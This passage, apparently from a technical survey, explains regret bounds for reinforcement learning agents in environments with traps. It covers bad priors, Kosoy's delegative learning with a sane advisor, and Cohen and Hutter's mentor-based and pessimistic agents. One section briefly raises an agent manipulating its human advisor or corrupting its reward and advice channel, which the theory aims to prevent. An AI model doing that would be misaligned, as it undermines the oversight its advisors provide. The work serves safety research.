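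A noisy test, such as the light that is correct with probability 0.9, also works in place of the booklet. A single reading is useless, because one in favour of the right lever only brings the odds from 9 to 1 back to even. But if the agent watches until the odds for one lever reach 6,561 to 1, it needs about four readings on average and then chooses wrongly once in 6,562 cases. With γ at 0.9999, its Bayesian regret is about 0.00055, mostly from the time spent watching.

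The test does not have to be perfectly safe either. If reading the booklet carries a 0.001 chance of ruin, Bayesian regret approaches 0.001 instead of zero. Strictly speaking, the prior is still unlearnable, but the agent loses a hundredth of what it would lose by guessing. This is one way to understand Kosoy's claim that a subjective bound requires only some actions to be approximately recoverable.

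Whether a lever counts as a trap also depends on whether the designer puts the agent's uncertainty in the prior over environments or inside the environment itself. Kosoy considers a version in which a coin flip inside the environment determines which lever is good. If the left lever is good 90% of the time, there is now only one environment, and even its optimal policy can't know how the coin fell. Pulling the left lever therefore has no regret, although the agent faces the same choice and the same 10% chance of hell as before.

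### Bayes-optimality and its computational cost

When regret can't go to zero, an agent can still do as well as its information allows. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it maximises expected reward averaged over the prior,

Σ over μ of ζ(μ) · V(π,μ).

Since V* doesn't depend on the policy, this amounts to minimising Bayesian regret. A Bayes-optimal agent pulls the left of the two untestable levers and accepts the 10% loss. In the booklet example, it reads first if γ is above 0.9.

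One condition compares the agent with the Bayes-optimal policy for its prior, instead of with a policy that already knows the environment, and requires the gap between them to vanish as γ approaches 1. Kosoy expected that a rational treatment of irreversible actions would still produce conditions like this, which resemble regret bounds. In the example of the untestable levers, an agent that pulls the left lever has a gap of zero, while PSRL's gap stays at 0.08.

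*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if any family of policies learns a countable class of environments, the Bayes-optimal policies learn it too, for every prior that gives each environment a positive probability. The Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest Bayesian regret, so its Bayesian regret goes to zero if any other policy's does. Its regret in environment μ is at most its Bayesian regret divided by μ's prior probability ζ(μ), so that regret goes to zero as well.

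Finding a Bayes-optimal policy is much harder than defining one. As with hidden states, the agent's beliefs become part of the state, so the planner can value an action for both its reward and what the agent learns from it. For a prior over MDPs, the resulting problem is called a Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP). *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) uses this framework to analyse the artificial rewards that designers add to guide exploration.

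Kosoy calls a method "weakly feasible" if its running time grows no faster than some power of the number of hypotheses. This is a generous standard, because a general agent needs an enormous number of hypotheses. According to Kosoy, Bayes-optimality doesn't meet even this standard, because it is NP-hard in the number of states and hypotheses. A fast method for it would also solve many famous problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The work can grow quickly when an agent plans what to learn. For example, if thirty tests are available, and each takes one step and rules out some of a thousand hypotheses, the agent has about a billion sets of tests to choose from, and how useful each test is depends on which others it runs.

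An agent can avoid this calculation if there are no traps. PSRL, for example, solves one sampled MDP at a time, and its Bayesian regret still goes to zero. For environments with traps, Kosoy regards finding a natural and tractable approximation to Bayes-optimality as the central question. She says that even checking whether a given prior is learnable is NP-hard. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* concludes that neither theory has a good model of what an agent should do when there may be traps.

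Kosoy has proposed an "expanding safety envelope". Each hypothesis comes with a list of safe actions, meaning actions that lose no long-term value if the hypothesis is true. The list includes at least one optimal action for every state. The agent starts by choosing at random among the actions that are on every hypothesis's list. It eventually settles into some set of states and learns how its actions work there. This rules out some hypotheses, and the remaining lists may have more actions in common, which would let the agent explore further.

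In the example with the levers and the light, both hypotheses list watching as safe, but they differ on which lever is safe. After watching long enough, the agent can rule out one hypothesis from how often the light points left. The remaining hypothesis lists the good lever as safe, so the agent can pull it. If the light behaved the same way in both environments, the agent would keep watching forever.

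Kosoy argues that checking whether this procedure will succeed for a given prior is weakly feasible. It is still an open question what regret bounds the procedure would give and how to find the most probable set of hypotheses for which it works. She also hopes to apply the idea to mistakes that are serious but reversible. When a bound depends on the diameter, the worst such mistake determines the guarantee for the whole run, even if the agent could easily foresee it. Kosoy would keep UCRL2's optimism for questions that the agent can settle with little loss and have it assume the worst about those that it can settle only with a large loss.

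### Priors that forbid exploration

A Bayes-optimal agent can have low Bayesian regret and still perform badly if its prior is bad. Suppose the agent with the machine assigns probability 0.99 to the hypothesis that servicing the machine leads to hell, with a reward of 0 forever, and 0.01 to the truth, that servicing makes the machine sound. If it never services the machine, it earns about 0.4 per step in the long run under either hypothesis. It expects servicing to earn at most 0.01·0.91, or about 0.009 per step, so it never tries it. Its Bayesian regret is only about 0.01·0.51, or 0.005 per step, but in the true environment it loses 0.51 per step forever, even though every action there is recoverable. Experience can't correct the mistake, because both hypotheses predict the same observations until the agent services the machine. Kosoy calls this kind of failure "Bayesian paranoia".

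A broader prior does not solve this problem. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that some universal priors, which exclude no computable environment, can keep AIXI, the Bayes-optimal agent for a universal prior, from taking a single exploratory action. For any universal prior, any computable policy and any small number ε, the proof constructs an environment that produces the observations the prior predicts as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first deviation, the environment gives zero reward forever. A new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture of environments a weight of ε/2. This new prior, which Leike and Hutter call dogmatic, is also universal.

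While the agent follows the policy, its observations can't change the relative weights of the two parts of the prior, so its probability that a deviation leads to hell stays at 1/(1+ε), and a deviation is worth at most ε/(1+ε). If ε is 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that deviating leads to hell, and it sticks to the policy as long as it expects a value above 0.01 from following it. In a game of predicting bits, such a prior can keep AIXI following a policy that gets only every third bit right, even though tossing a coin would get half of them right.

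*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes other bad universal priors. One makes every action look equally good to an agent that cares only about a fixed number of steps. Another prevents AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing resources, from taking any action.

These results are consistent with the theorem that Bayes-optimal policies learn any learnable class, because the class of all computable environments isn't learnable. Leike and Hutter note an exception to their own result, which is that the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the class contains only ergodic MDPs and the agent's planning horizon grows without limit. The dogmatic prior depends on a hell with no exit, which no ergodic MDP contains. So AIXI's decision rule could pass Kosoy's sanity test and still fail with the prior the designer gives it.

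One remedy for the agent's paranoia is to make it explore more than is optimal under its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives Thompson sampling as an example. But the extra exploration again produces an agent that has to try everything. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp, which also adds exploration, has to take actions even when it assigns a high probability to their being extremely damaging or dangerous.

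Another reply is to dismiss the bad priors as unnatural. A universal prior depends on the choice of a universal Turing machine, in effect a programming language, and gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. The designer could require a language whose programs can be translated to and from some standard language with little extra code. But this does little to exclude the dogmatic prior. When ε is 0.01, its language needs only 7 extra bits to run programs written in the standard one. Translation in the other direction must include a description of the dogmatic policy, but that can be short too. The designer would also still have to choose the standard language, and Leike and Hutter report that an attempt to identify a natural one failed.

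A third reply is to give the agent better knowledge. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that prior knowledge limits how much utility anyone can guarantee, so the agent should do at least as well as its designer's knowledge allows. Few designers could write all of that knowledge into a prior, so Kosoy has the agent get the rest from an advisor.

All of this assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example in which it isn't. An agent has a good action and a bad one, and neither affects what it observes. Its observations start to spell out a message in Morse code, promising a large reward if the agent keeps choosing the bad action until a certain step. If the only hypotheses that predict such messages also predict that the promise will be kept, the agent complies. No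 reward comes, and the observations then spell out an apology and the same promise. With certain priors, a Bayes-optimal agent chooses the bad action for most of its life. This happens even though the hypothesis class is learnable and none of its hypotheses contains a trap, because the class doesn't include an environment where the promises are false.

### Whether enough real actions are recoverable

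The dispute between Kosoy and Cohen over recoverable actions is partly about a definition and partly about whether the real world contains enough approximately recoverable actions for the agent to learn what it needs to know. A subjective bound is useful only if the world contains enough of them.

Kosoy speculates that human history might be roughly like episodic learning, with each life as an episode. Kosoy's reasons are that evolution, in billions of years of trial and error, has never produced a gene sequence that destroyed all life, and that it seems difficult for one person or a small group to lead all of humanity into a trap. Kosoy remarks that the hypothesis doesn't bode well for humanity's chances of surviving the risks from AI.

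The researcher who raised the example of nuclear war wasn't convinced, and replied that most species have gone extinct and that trial and error could not have replaced thinking ahead, either in dealing with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer or in preventing nuclear war. Kosoy answered that countries acted on the ozone layer only after some of the damage was apparent, and that thinking ahead is part of learning in her sense. She wants to describe worlds in which an agent can learn enough about a trap before reaching it. The historical record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be around to record it if humanity had gone extinct.

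Kosoy accepts that physical processes are not strictly reversible. She suggests that the world may be effectively reversible for humanity as long as nobody applies too much "optimization power" to it, given a steady source of usable energy such as the sun. If so, whether an action is recoverable depends on the agent as well as the world, and evidence from people or weak machines may not carry over to a much more capable agent.

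Direct evidence would have to show how often trial actions cause lasting harm. Suppose an agent needs 1,000 trial actions to learn its environment, and each carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruin. The total risk is then about 1%, which might be acceptable. But to show with 95% confidence that the chance per action is that low, engineers would need about 300,000 comparable trials without a disaster. They might manage this for routine actions in a workshop. No such record exists for an action that nobody has tried, so the agent has to estimate the risk from its prior.

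## Learning with an advisor that only avoids traps

When an agent can't safely test an action and its prior doesn't settle whether the action is safe, it needs another source of information, such as an expert. A surgeon or a spacecraft operator knows many actions that nobody should take. In 2019, Kosoy proved a regret bound for a setting based on this idea, called delegative reinforcement learning. The agent can delegate any decision to an advisor, who only has to avoid traps and occasionally make a good choice.

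Kosoy's advisor can be far from optimal, unlike the optimal teacher in Cohen's objection. The share of steps on which the agent consults the advisor goes to zero as the agent plans further ahead.

### The sane advisor

At each step, the agent either takes an ordinary action or delegates to the advisor. If it delegates, the advisor picks an ordinary action, which affects the environment as if the agent had taken it. The agent then sees the advisor's choice and the next state.

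To define a good enough advisor, Kosoy looks at the highest value the agent can still attain after each action, in the limit as γ approaches 1. An action is safe in a given state if no other action there has a higher limit. A safe action may waste time, but it doesn't cost a fixed share of long-run value. An advisor is ε-sane for an MDP if, in every state,

- it takes only safe actions, and
- it takes some long-run optimal action (one that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1) with probability greater than ε.

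For example, suppose the machine that can be sound or worn has a red button and a green button. One services the machine and the other permanently wrecks it. When the machine is sound, the advisor always runs it. When the machine is worn, the advisor runs it with probability 0.8 and presses the correct button with probability 0.2. Running a worn machine is a safe mistake because the agent can service it later. So this advisor is ε-sane for every ε below 0.2.

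The agent starts with N hypotheses that share the same reward function. Each hypothesis combines a set of transition probabilities with an advisor policy that is ε-sane for the resulting MDP. If red is the correct button under one hypothesis and green under another, a sane advisor has to act differently under each, so the agent can learn which hypothesis is true by watching the advisor. The advisor must therefore already know which button is correct, and whether such advisors exist is a separate question.

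### How the agent decides when to ask

Kosoy's algorithm is a variant of PSRL. For a given γ, the designer chooses an interval length L and a threshold η. The agent starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 1/N and then proceeds as follows.

1. At the start of each interval of L steps, it draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs.
2. At each step, it finds an action that is long-run optimal under this hypothesis and that the advisor would take with probability above ε.
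3. It takes the action if the advisor might take it under every hypothesis still in play. If the advisor would never take it under one of them, the agent delegates.
4. It updates its beliefs on the new state and, after delegating, on the advisor's choice.
5. It drops every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below η and rescales the rest.

If the agent drops the hypothesis it is following, then for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the test in step 3, and delegates to the advisor when no action passes.

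The test works because a sane advisor takes only safe actions, so any action that the advisor might take under the true hypothesis is safe. The agent need not have seen the advisor take the action, or even have visited the state, because the hypotheses also cover states that the agent has never seen.

In the two-button example, the agent runs the machine without asking while it is in good condition, since the advisor would do so under either hypothesis. Suppose the machine wears out while the agent is following the hypothesis that green is correct. The advisor would never press green under the other hypothesis, so the agent delegates. Each time it delegates, the advisor runs the machine with probability 0.8, which tells the agent nothing. Eventually the advisor presses a button, and the agent drops the wrong hypothesis and never needs to ask again. This takes five delegations on average.

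In this example, a single observation rules out a hypothesis completely. Usually, evidence only makes a false hypothesis less and less likely. If the agent never dropped unlikely hypotheses, one with a probability of one in a billion could keep it delegating indefinitely. Dropping them avoids this, but the agent risks dropping the true hypothesis and then entering a trap.

### The theorem and its four terms

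The bound depends on the cost of a mistake that isn't fatal. For each MDP, Kosoy takes the fastest rate at which the optimal value of any state changes as the discount factor varies between γ and 1. A safe but poor action costs at most about 1−γ times this rate, so the rate measures the cost in steps of reward, much as the bias span does. For the two-button machine it is about 0.83. Let t̄ be its average over the hypotheses, and A the number of actions. The regret, averaged over the N hypotheses, is at most

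C · [ ηN + t̄/L + √( (1−γ)·L·ln N / η ) + (1−γ)·L·ln N·(1/ε + A) / η² ],

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem.

The first term comes from the risk of dropping the true hypothesis. The agent drops hypotheses on at most N−1 occasions, and each time it drops the true one with probability at most η.

The second term accounts for the regret that arises because the agent may end an interval in a poor position. Each interval adds about (1−γ)·t̄, because the agent has taken only safe actions, and discounting makes all but about the first 1/((1−γ)L) intervals negligible. Without the advisor, an interval could add as much as 1, because the agent might end it in a trap.

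The third is the loss from following wrong hypotheses. When the agent earns less in an interval than it would have by following the true hypothesis, it also learns something on average, as in other proofs about PSRL. It can learn at most ln N nats in total, which is its initial uncertainty.

The same limit applies to delegations. Suppose the agent delegates because it is unsure whether the action it wants is safe. Under hypotheses with a total probability of at least η, the advisor takes that action with probability above ε, and under others with a total of at least η, it never does. The advisor's choice therefore carries information of order ηε or more, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε). The proof gets the fourth term by counting each delegation as if it lost the reward of a whole interval, and dividing by η once more because the agent may draw the true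 hypothesis with a probability as low as η.

A higher threshold means fewer delegations but a greater risk of dropping the truth. Kosoy balances the terms by letting η shrink in proportion to (1−γ)^(1/4) and L grow in proportion to (1−γ)^(−1/4). For a long enough planning horizon, the regret under every single hypothesis is then at most

C · ( N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t̄ + 1) )^(1/4) · (1−γ)^(1/4),

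with a different constant C. The probability of more than K delegations is at most C times the sum of two terms. The first is the regret bound above without its C, and the second is

(1/K) · ( N⁶ · (ln N)³ · (1/ε + A)³ / (1−γ) )^(1/4).

Regret thus goes to zero as the agent becomes more patient, even though the environment contains traps and never resets. The rate is slower than without traps. For a planning horizon of 100 million steps, (1−γ)^(1/4) is 0.01, while (1−γ)^(1/2), the rate in Kosoy's bound for environments without traps, is 0.0001.

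### Why the agent can't simply ask every time

An agent that always delegates to a sane advisor never enters a trap, but it can earn less reward than the best policy. With the two-button machine, the advisor earns about 0.77 per step in the long run, because it keeps running the machine after the machine has worn out. The best policy earns 0.91, so an agent that always delegates loses about 0.14 per step, however long it runs.

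Kosoy makes the same point with bandits, where every action is safe, so an advisor that chooses among ten actions at random is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1. If one action always gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, an agent that always delegates averages 0.1 per step and has a regret of 0.9 for every γ.

The learning agent uses the advisor only as evidence about which actions are safe, and works out for itself which safe action is best. It can therefore do much better than the advisor, which it could not do by copying it.

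### The bound in numbers

Take two hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1, t̄ = 1 and 1−γ = 10⁻⁸. At one step per second, this horizon is a little over three years. The interval length comes to about 70 steps and the threshold η to about 0.014, so the agent has at most a 1.4% chance of ever dropping the true hypothesis. The regret is at most about

0.06 · C,

and the probability of more than K delegations is at most about C·(0.06 + 1,400/K). So the number of delegations is around 1,400, apart from the unknown constant. One lemma in the proof has no unknown constant. It implies that, if the agent never drops the true hypothesis, it delegates at most about 1,280 times on average, or roughly once in 78,000 steps of the horizon.

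Kosoy proves only that C exists. If C is above 17.5, the regret bound exceeds 1 and is meaningless at this horizon. The bound also improves slowly, since halving it takes a horizon 16 times as long.

The two-button machine nearly fits these numbers, except that it has three actions instead of two. Each time the agent delegates and the advisor only runs the worn machine, the agent loses about 0.51, and this happens four times on average. If the agent was following the wrong hypothesis when it learned the truth, it may lose up to 36 more by the end of the interval. Its expected loss is therefore below 40 steps' worth of reward, while the bound allows 6 million times C. As with UCRL2, the bound shows how regret scales but predicts it poorly for an easy problem.

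With a million hypotheses, which is few for a general agent, the bound is useless in practice. It grows with N^1.5, which is 10⁹ here, and this factor alone keeps the bound above 1 until 1−γ is near 10⁻³⁶. With the other factors included and C set to 1, the bound drops below 1 only when 1−γ falls to about 3×10⁻³⁹.

Much of this comes from the crude step from an average to a worst case, which adds a factor of N. The regret averaged over the prior grows only with √N. For a million hypotheses, the bound on the average becomes informative at a horizon of about 3×10¹⁴ steps, which is still about ten million years at one step per second.

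### From a nearly rational advisor to a sane one

The requirements on the advisor were stricter at first. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the 2017 post that introduced delegation, the agent doesn't see the rewards and has to infer them from the advisor's behaviour. The environment need not be an MDP, but the advisor must be nearly rational, which means that its probability of taking an action falls exponentially with the value the action would lose.

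A parameter β controls how sharply it falls, and β has to grow faster than t^(2/3), where t is the planning horizon. A reader explained the exponent in a comment. Suppose the agent acts alone whenever it expects to lose less than 1/(β·t^(1/x)) by doing so. Over t steps, it loses about t^(1−1/x)/β by acting alone. It also delegates about t^(2/x) times and loses about 1/β each time, for a total of about t^(2/x)/β. The two totals are equal when x is 3, and both are then about t^(2/3)/β, which goes to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

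Kosoy gave a small example in the same discussion. One action leads to a trap, another earns 0, and a third earns 1. The advisor almost never takes the action that leads to the trap, but it takes the action that earns 1 only slightly more often than the one that earns 0, so it earns about half the possible reward. The agent doesn't know which action is which, so it has six hypotheses. It delegates on the order of t^(2/3) times, sees which action the advisor takes most often, and takes that action from then on.

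The advisor has to favour the best action in every situation, if only slightly, which is an awkward requirement.

 

In October 2017, Kosoy dropped this requirement. The new version lets the agent see its rewards and assumes a finite MDP, and it only requires the advisor to be sane. The advisor may choose among the safe actions almost at random. Total regret over n steps is of order n^(3/4), which is worse than the n^(2/3) of the inverse version. The new condition is stricter in one respect, because a sane advisor must have no chance of entering a trap, while a nearly rational one may have a tiny chance.

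Both versions assume that the advisor in effect knows the environment. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that this is unrealistic and also considers an advisor who only has beliefs about the environment. If the agent assumes those beliefs are well calibrated, its performance approaches that of the Bayes-optimal policy for them. For example, if the advisor is 90% sure which of the two untestable levers is good, the agent does as well as that knowledge allows, but it can't remove the remaining danger.

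### When the advisor is compromised or outmatched

An advisor can also stop being reliable. Somebody might tamper with the channel that carries the advice, or the agent might manipulate the person who gives it. Kosoy calls a state corrupt if the advice and the reward signal are no longer reliable there. The October post requires sanity only in uncorrupt states. In those states, the advisor must never take an action that could lead to a corrupt state, and at least one nearly optimal action must be certain to avoid corruption. Under these assumptions, the regret bound keeps the same rate.

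The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work, says in its announcement *New paper* (2019) that under these assumptions the agent will never have its reward or advice channel corrupted. This is slightly too strong, because the agent may drop the true hypothesis, but the chance of this goes to zero as γ approaches 1. MIRI adds that the same protection covers harmful changes the agent might make to itself, and acknowledges that the models rest on many unrealistic simplifications.

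Kosoy called the condition unrealistic for humans because it assumes an advisor who can already avoid every catastrophe. Suppose a disaster has a small chance of happening at each step until somebody prevents it. Any delay then reduces long-run value, so a sane advisor would have to take the best countermeasure immediately, and there would be little need for the agent.

*Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, posted in November 2017, relaxes the condition. It divides the uncorrupt states into safe ones and dangerous ones, where a catastrophe may strike at any step with a probability of about δ. The advisor has to be fully sane only in the safe states. In dangerous states, it may lose long-run value at a rate of about δ per step. If the optimal policy needs τ steps on average to end the danger, the regret is of order

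max( δ/(1−γ), 1 ) · ( τ·(1−γ) )^(1/4) + τδ.

In the post's main example, the agent has to enter a secret string of n bits. It can add a bit or delete the last one, and confirming a wrong string causes the catastrophe. The advisor types at random. It nearly always deletes a wrong string and confirms the right one with probability ε, so it can recognise the answer but can't find it efficiently. The agent has a fixed number of hypotheses about the string, and can type a candidate and see how the advisor reacts.

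The post sets δ to n⁻⁵ and 1−γ to n⁻⁶. With n = 40, a catastrophe happens about once in 100 million steps, while there are over a trillion possible strings, so the advisor alone will almost certainly fail. A policy that knows the string needs about 40 steps, at a risk of roughly 4 in 10 million. The agent's chance of catastrophe is of order n^(−1/4), which goes to zero slowly as n grows. Ignoring the constant factor, it is 0.4 for n = 40 and falls to 0.1 only when n reaches 10,000.

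The theorem therefore proves that an agent can in principle handle a danger that defeats its advisor, but it applies only to slow dangers. With a horizon of 100 million steps and τ = 40, the bound falls below 1 only if catastrophes are at least 2.5 million steps apart on average, again leaving out the constant. The advisor must also remain sane once the danger has passed. The post describes this condition as fairly realistic, since it requires only some arrangement of the world that the advisor would endorse and that would not lead to another catastrophe.

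### The objections in the comments

A reader called Tom objected to the inverse version. A nearly rational advisor takes every action with some positive probability, including the one that leads to a trap. An agent that relies on this advisor will therefore enter the trap with positive probability, and its regret will be linear.

Kosoy answered that this holds for a single fixed policy, but that in the theorem both the agent's policy and the advisor's depend on the planning horizon t. If the probability p(t) of entering a trap goes to zero as t grows, the loss of about p(t)·t is sublinear. Tom also suggested that an agent facing any risk would always do better to ask the advisor. Kosoy replied that the loss from a trap is bounded, so the agent can accept a small enough risk and act alone on most steps.

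The reply is mathematically correct, but it requires the advisor to become more careful as the stakes grow, which a human advisor may not do. Suppose a person enters a trap once in a million delegations. In the numerical example above, with 1,400 delegations, the total risk is about 0.14%. If the horizon grows from 10⁸ to 10¹⁶ steps, the number of delegations grows a hundredfold and the risk reaches 13%. Tom's objection therefore holds in the limit for an advisor with a fixed error rate, although the risk may be acceptable over any horizon that matters. Only the assumption that the advisor is sane rules the objection out.

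Cohen doubted that the October post covers more than ergodic MDPs because it discards all states the agent can't reach from its initial state, which he remarked might leave a single state. Kosoy had not replied under the post by March 2026, but the objection seems to be mistaken. Discarding unreachable states does not remove traps, because a trap is dangerous only if the agent can reach it. In Heaven or Hell, the agent can reach both heaven and hell from the start, so both remain in the MDP even though it can't return from either. A single state is left only if no action leads out of the initial state, and then there is nothing to learn. The condition on the advisor rules out a fatal mistake, and the theorem does not require a way back from a trap.

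Cohen also questioned the post's remark that standard regret bounds apply only to episodes. He was right, since UCRL2's bound covers a single run. The 2019 paper corrects the remark, stating that most known bounds either are episodic or assume there are no traps.

### Beyond finite MDPs

Kosoy expected the result to extend to a much larger class of environments, but not to all of them. In her counterexample, the agent is in one of two worlds and prepares for a long period, taking action a or b at each step until it decides to commit. It then receives rewards for as long as it prepared. The reward rate equals the share of a's in its preparation in the first world, and the share of b's in the second. After that it receives nothing.

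One wrong step of preparation loses only about one step's reward, so a sane advisor may toss a coin between a and b in either world. The agent then sees the same things in both worlds until it commits, and by then it is too late to change anything. The two shares add up to 1, so in one of the worlds the agent gets at most half of what it could have had. Each mistake is minor, but together they lose a fixed share of the total. This can't happen in a finite MDP, because its states can't hold a count that grows without limit.

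For such environments, the advisor would have to meet a stronger condition than sanity. Kosoy has considered ruling out small losses that appear only much later, but worried that this would require too much of the advisor.

She has also sketched a version that demands less of the advisor, allowing it to lose long-run value slowly. The agent would have to keep its behaviour statistically close to the advisor's, so that it too could lose value only slowly, and would aim for the best policy within that limit. She also expects that a bound is possible in terms of the dimensions used in her result without resets, instead of N. Such a bound could stay small even with very many hypotheses.

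## Mentors in infinite-state and general environments

Kosoy's agent needs a finite MDP and a finite list of hypotheses, and an agent in the open world has neither. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and their co-authors drop both requirements, allow almost any environment, and prove what happens as time goes to infinity. Benjamin Plaut and his co-authors instead assume that what is right in one state is nearly right in similar states, which lets them prove a regret bound.

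### Exploring only through a mentor

After proving a theorem about agents that must try everything, Cohen and colleagues responded with Mentee, an agent that never explores by itself. At each step, Mentee either takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs or defers to a mentor, who then picks the action. It starts with a prior over all computable environments and a separate prior over possible mentor policies. The mentor may be far from optimal, but the designer has to trust the mentor not to cause the harm that reckless exploration could. If the task is flying, for example, the mentor should be a pilot.

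In some related work, a person watches the agent and blocks dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer that method wherever the person can recognise danger in time, but they doubt that people can do so in many complex environments. A person may avoid a fatal plan only because it is too long and strange for them to think of, and may not recognise it when the agent begins to carry it out.

Mentee decides when to defer by estimating how much it would learn. It measures what it learns as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its beliefs after and before an observation. Suppose a lever pays 1 or 0 with an unknown probability, and the agent starts out thinking every probability equally likely. The first pull brings 0.19 nats of information on average. After a hundred pulls, one more brings about 0.005. The probability that Mentee defers is

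Σ over m ≥ 1, Σ over k from 0 to m−1 of 1/(m²(m+1)) · min( 1, (η/m)·G(m,k) ),

where G(m,k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, from letting the mentor act for m steps in a row. The constant η sets how eager it is to learn, and k can't exceed the number of steps so far. The weights add up to 1, so the result is a probability. The sum covers every length m because a single step with the mentor may teach nothing if the lesson lies at the end of a ten-step route. The terms with k above 0 keep the chance of deferring up until such a lesson is over.

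Cohen and colleagues prove that if Mentee's planning horizon stays bounded, then with probability 1 its chance of deferring to the mentor goes to zero, and the value of its policy ends up at least as high as the mentor's, apart from a gap that vanishes.

The proof assumes that the prior has finite entropy, so Mentee has only a finite amount to learn. If its chance of deferring to the mentor exceeded, say, 1% infinitely often, it would gain some minimum amount of information infinitely often, and the total would be infinite. Once Mentee has nothing left to learn from the mentor, it correctly predicts what would follow if the mentor took over. It also correctly predicts the results of its own policy, because it sees them at every step. It chooses the policy with the highest predicted value, so in the limit it can't do worse than the mentor.

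### The experiment with traps

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on their 10×10 grids with traps, which also had walls and reward dispensers. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

Mentee started without a map and assigned equal probability to each cell being empty or holding a wall, a dispenser or a trap. It also had to learn the mentor's habits, with 15 possible habits in each cell, one for every non-empty set of the four directions. This makes about 4×10¹¹⁷ possible mentor policies, which Mentee could handle because it treated the habits in different cells as independent. All agents planned six steps ahead with an approximate tree search.

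Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and its own mentor. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points). This share fell slowly, and whenever the mentor wandered away from a dispenser, Mentee took some time to return.

The three rivals had no mentor, so they lacked information about the traps that Mentee could use. The comparison with the mentor is more interesting, because a mentor who can only avoid traps earns little, and Mentee used such a mentor's help to do better. It is unclear whether this would hold outside a small grid, with a mentor who doesn't have a map of the traps.

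### An agent that assumes the worst

Mentee explores safely, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it may generalise badly and walk into a trap while following its own plan. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) tried to make an agent's own plans safer too.

Their agent ranks its world-models by their current probability and selects from the top until the models' combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95. It then rates each policy by the lowest expected reward that any selected model predicts, which Cohen and Hutter call the pessimistic value, and follows the policy with the highest rating. Some earlier algorithms guarded against the worst possible outcome, but Cohen and Hutter note that this extreme pessimism did more harm than good in Gaskett's 2003 experiments. With β below 1, their agent can ignore the least likely models.

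A pessimist has little reason to explore, so this agent also has a mentor. At each step, it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random from its beliefs and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. It defers to the mentor if the result exceeds its own best pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, or if its best pessimistic value is 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that, like Mentee, this agent defers less and less often and, in the limit, does at least as well as the mentor.

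Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be any event that a computer can recognise within certain limits on time and memory, and suppose the agent's model class contains every world-model that a computer can run within similar limits. The probability that the agent, rather than the mentor, ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c·w),

where w is the prior probability of the true environment.

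The proof uses a twin of the true environment that behaves identically until E happens and gives a reward of 0 forever after. The constant c is the twin's prior probability divided by w. Until E happens, the agent's observations fit both environments equally well, so this ratio doesn't change. If β is high enough, the twin therefore stays among the models that the agent considers. Any policy that starts by causing E then has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent either picks a better policy or defers. The true environment's probability might fall so far that the agent stops considering the twin, but this is unlikely, and the formula bounds the probability of this happening.

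The "Try Everything" proof uses the same construction, except that the new action leads to heaven instead of hell. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior also makes AIXI expect hell if it tries anything new, so it follows a bad policy forever. The pessimistic agent avoids getting stuck this way because it can defer to a mentor.

Suppose the true environment has a prior probability of 0.001 and its twin has a hundredth of that. To keep the risk below 1% under the bound, the designer must set 1−β to 10⁻⁷, so the agent has to consider models that cover 99.99999% of its beliefs. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first. If this raises the probability of the true environment to one half, 1−β can be 500 times larger, or 5×10⁻⁵.

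The theorem applies to good novelties as well as bad ones, so with β high enough, the agent will probably not be the first to do something useful either. It can still do better than its mentor by using familiar actions. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives ½. However pessimistic the agent is, it chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

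Neither agent is practical, because the calculations are feasible only for very simple classes of models. Cohen and Hutter offer their agent as an ideal for others to approximate.

### Why these guarantees aren't regret bounds

Both performance results compare the agent with the mentor starting from the agent's current situation. Asymptotic optimality makes the same comparison, but with the optimal policy instead of a mentor. Under either standard, an agent can perform well even after it has ruined its prospects, because the policy it is compared with starts from the same ruined situation.

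On its first step, Mentee has no earlier estimates, so only the terms with k = 0 in its formula count. They add up to at most π²/6 − 1, or about 0.645, whatever η is. In front of the two levers of Heaven or Hell, Mentee therefore acts alone with a probability of at least 0.35 and pulls the lever it favours. In one of the two environments this lever leads to hell, and there its regret is at least 0.35·T, even if the mentor would have pulled the right lever every time. Both theorems still hold, because the mentor would also earn 0 in hell, which leaves no gap between its reward and Mentee's, and because Mentee stops asking when it has nothing left to learn.

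The pessimistic agent can do better here. If it gives each environment a probability of one half and β is 0.95, its set contains both environments. Each lever then has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent defers and the mentor pulls the right one. But if the agent starts out 99% sure of the wrong environment, the set contains only that one, and the agent goes to hell.

The safety theorem applies from the start of the agent's life, so it includes early mistakes. But it covers only one event at a time, with β chosen for that event, and it doesn't limit how much reward the agent loses. Cohen and Hutter say they would have preferred finite-time bounds, but that traps make regret bounds impossible in general environments. They call finding the strongest attainable standard an open problem.

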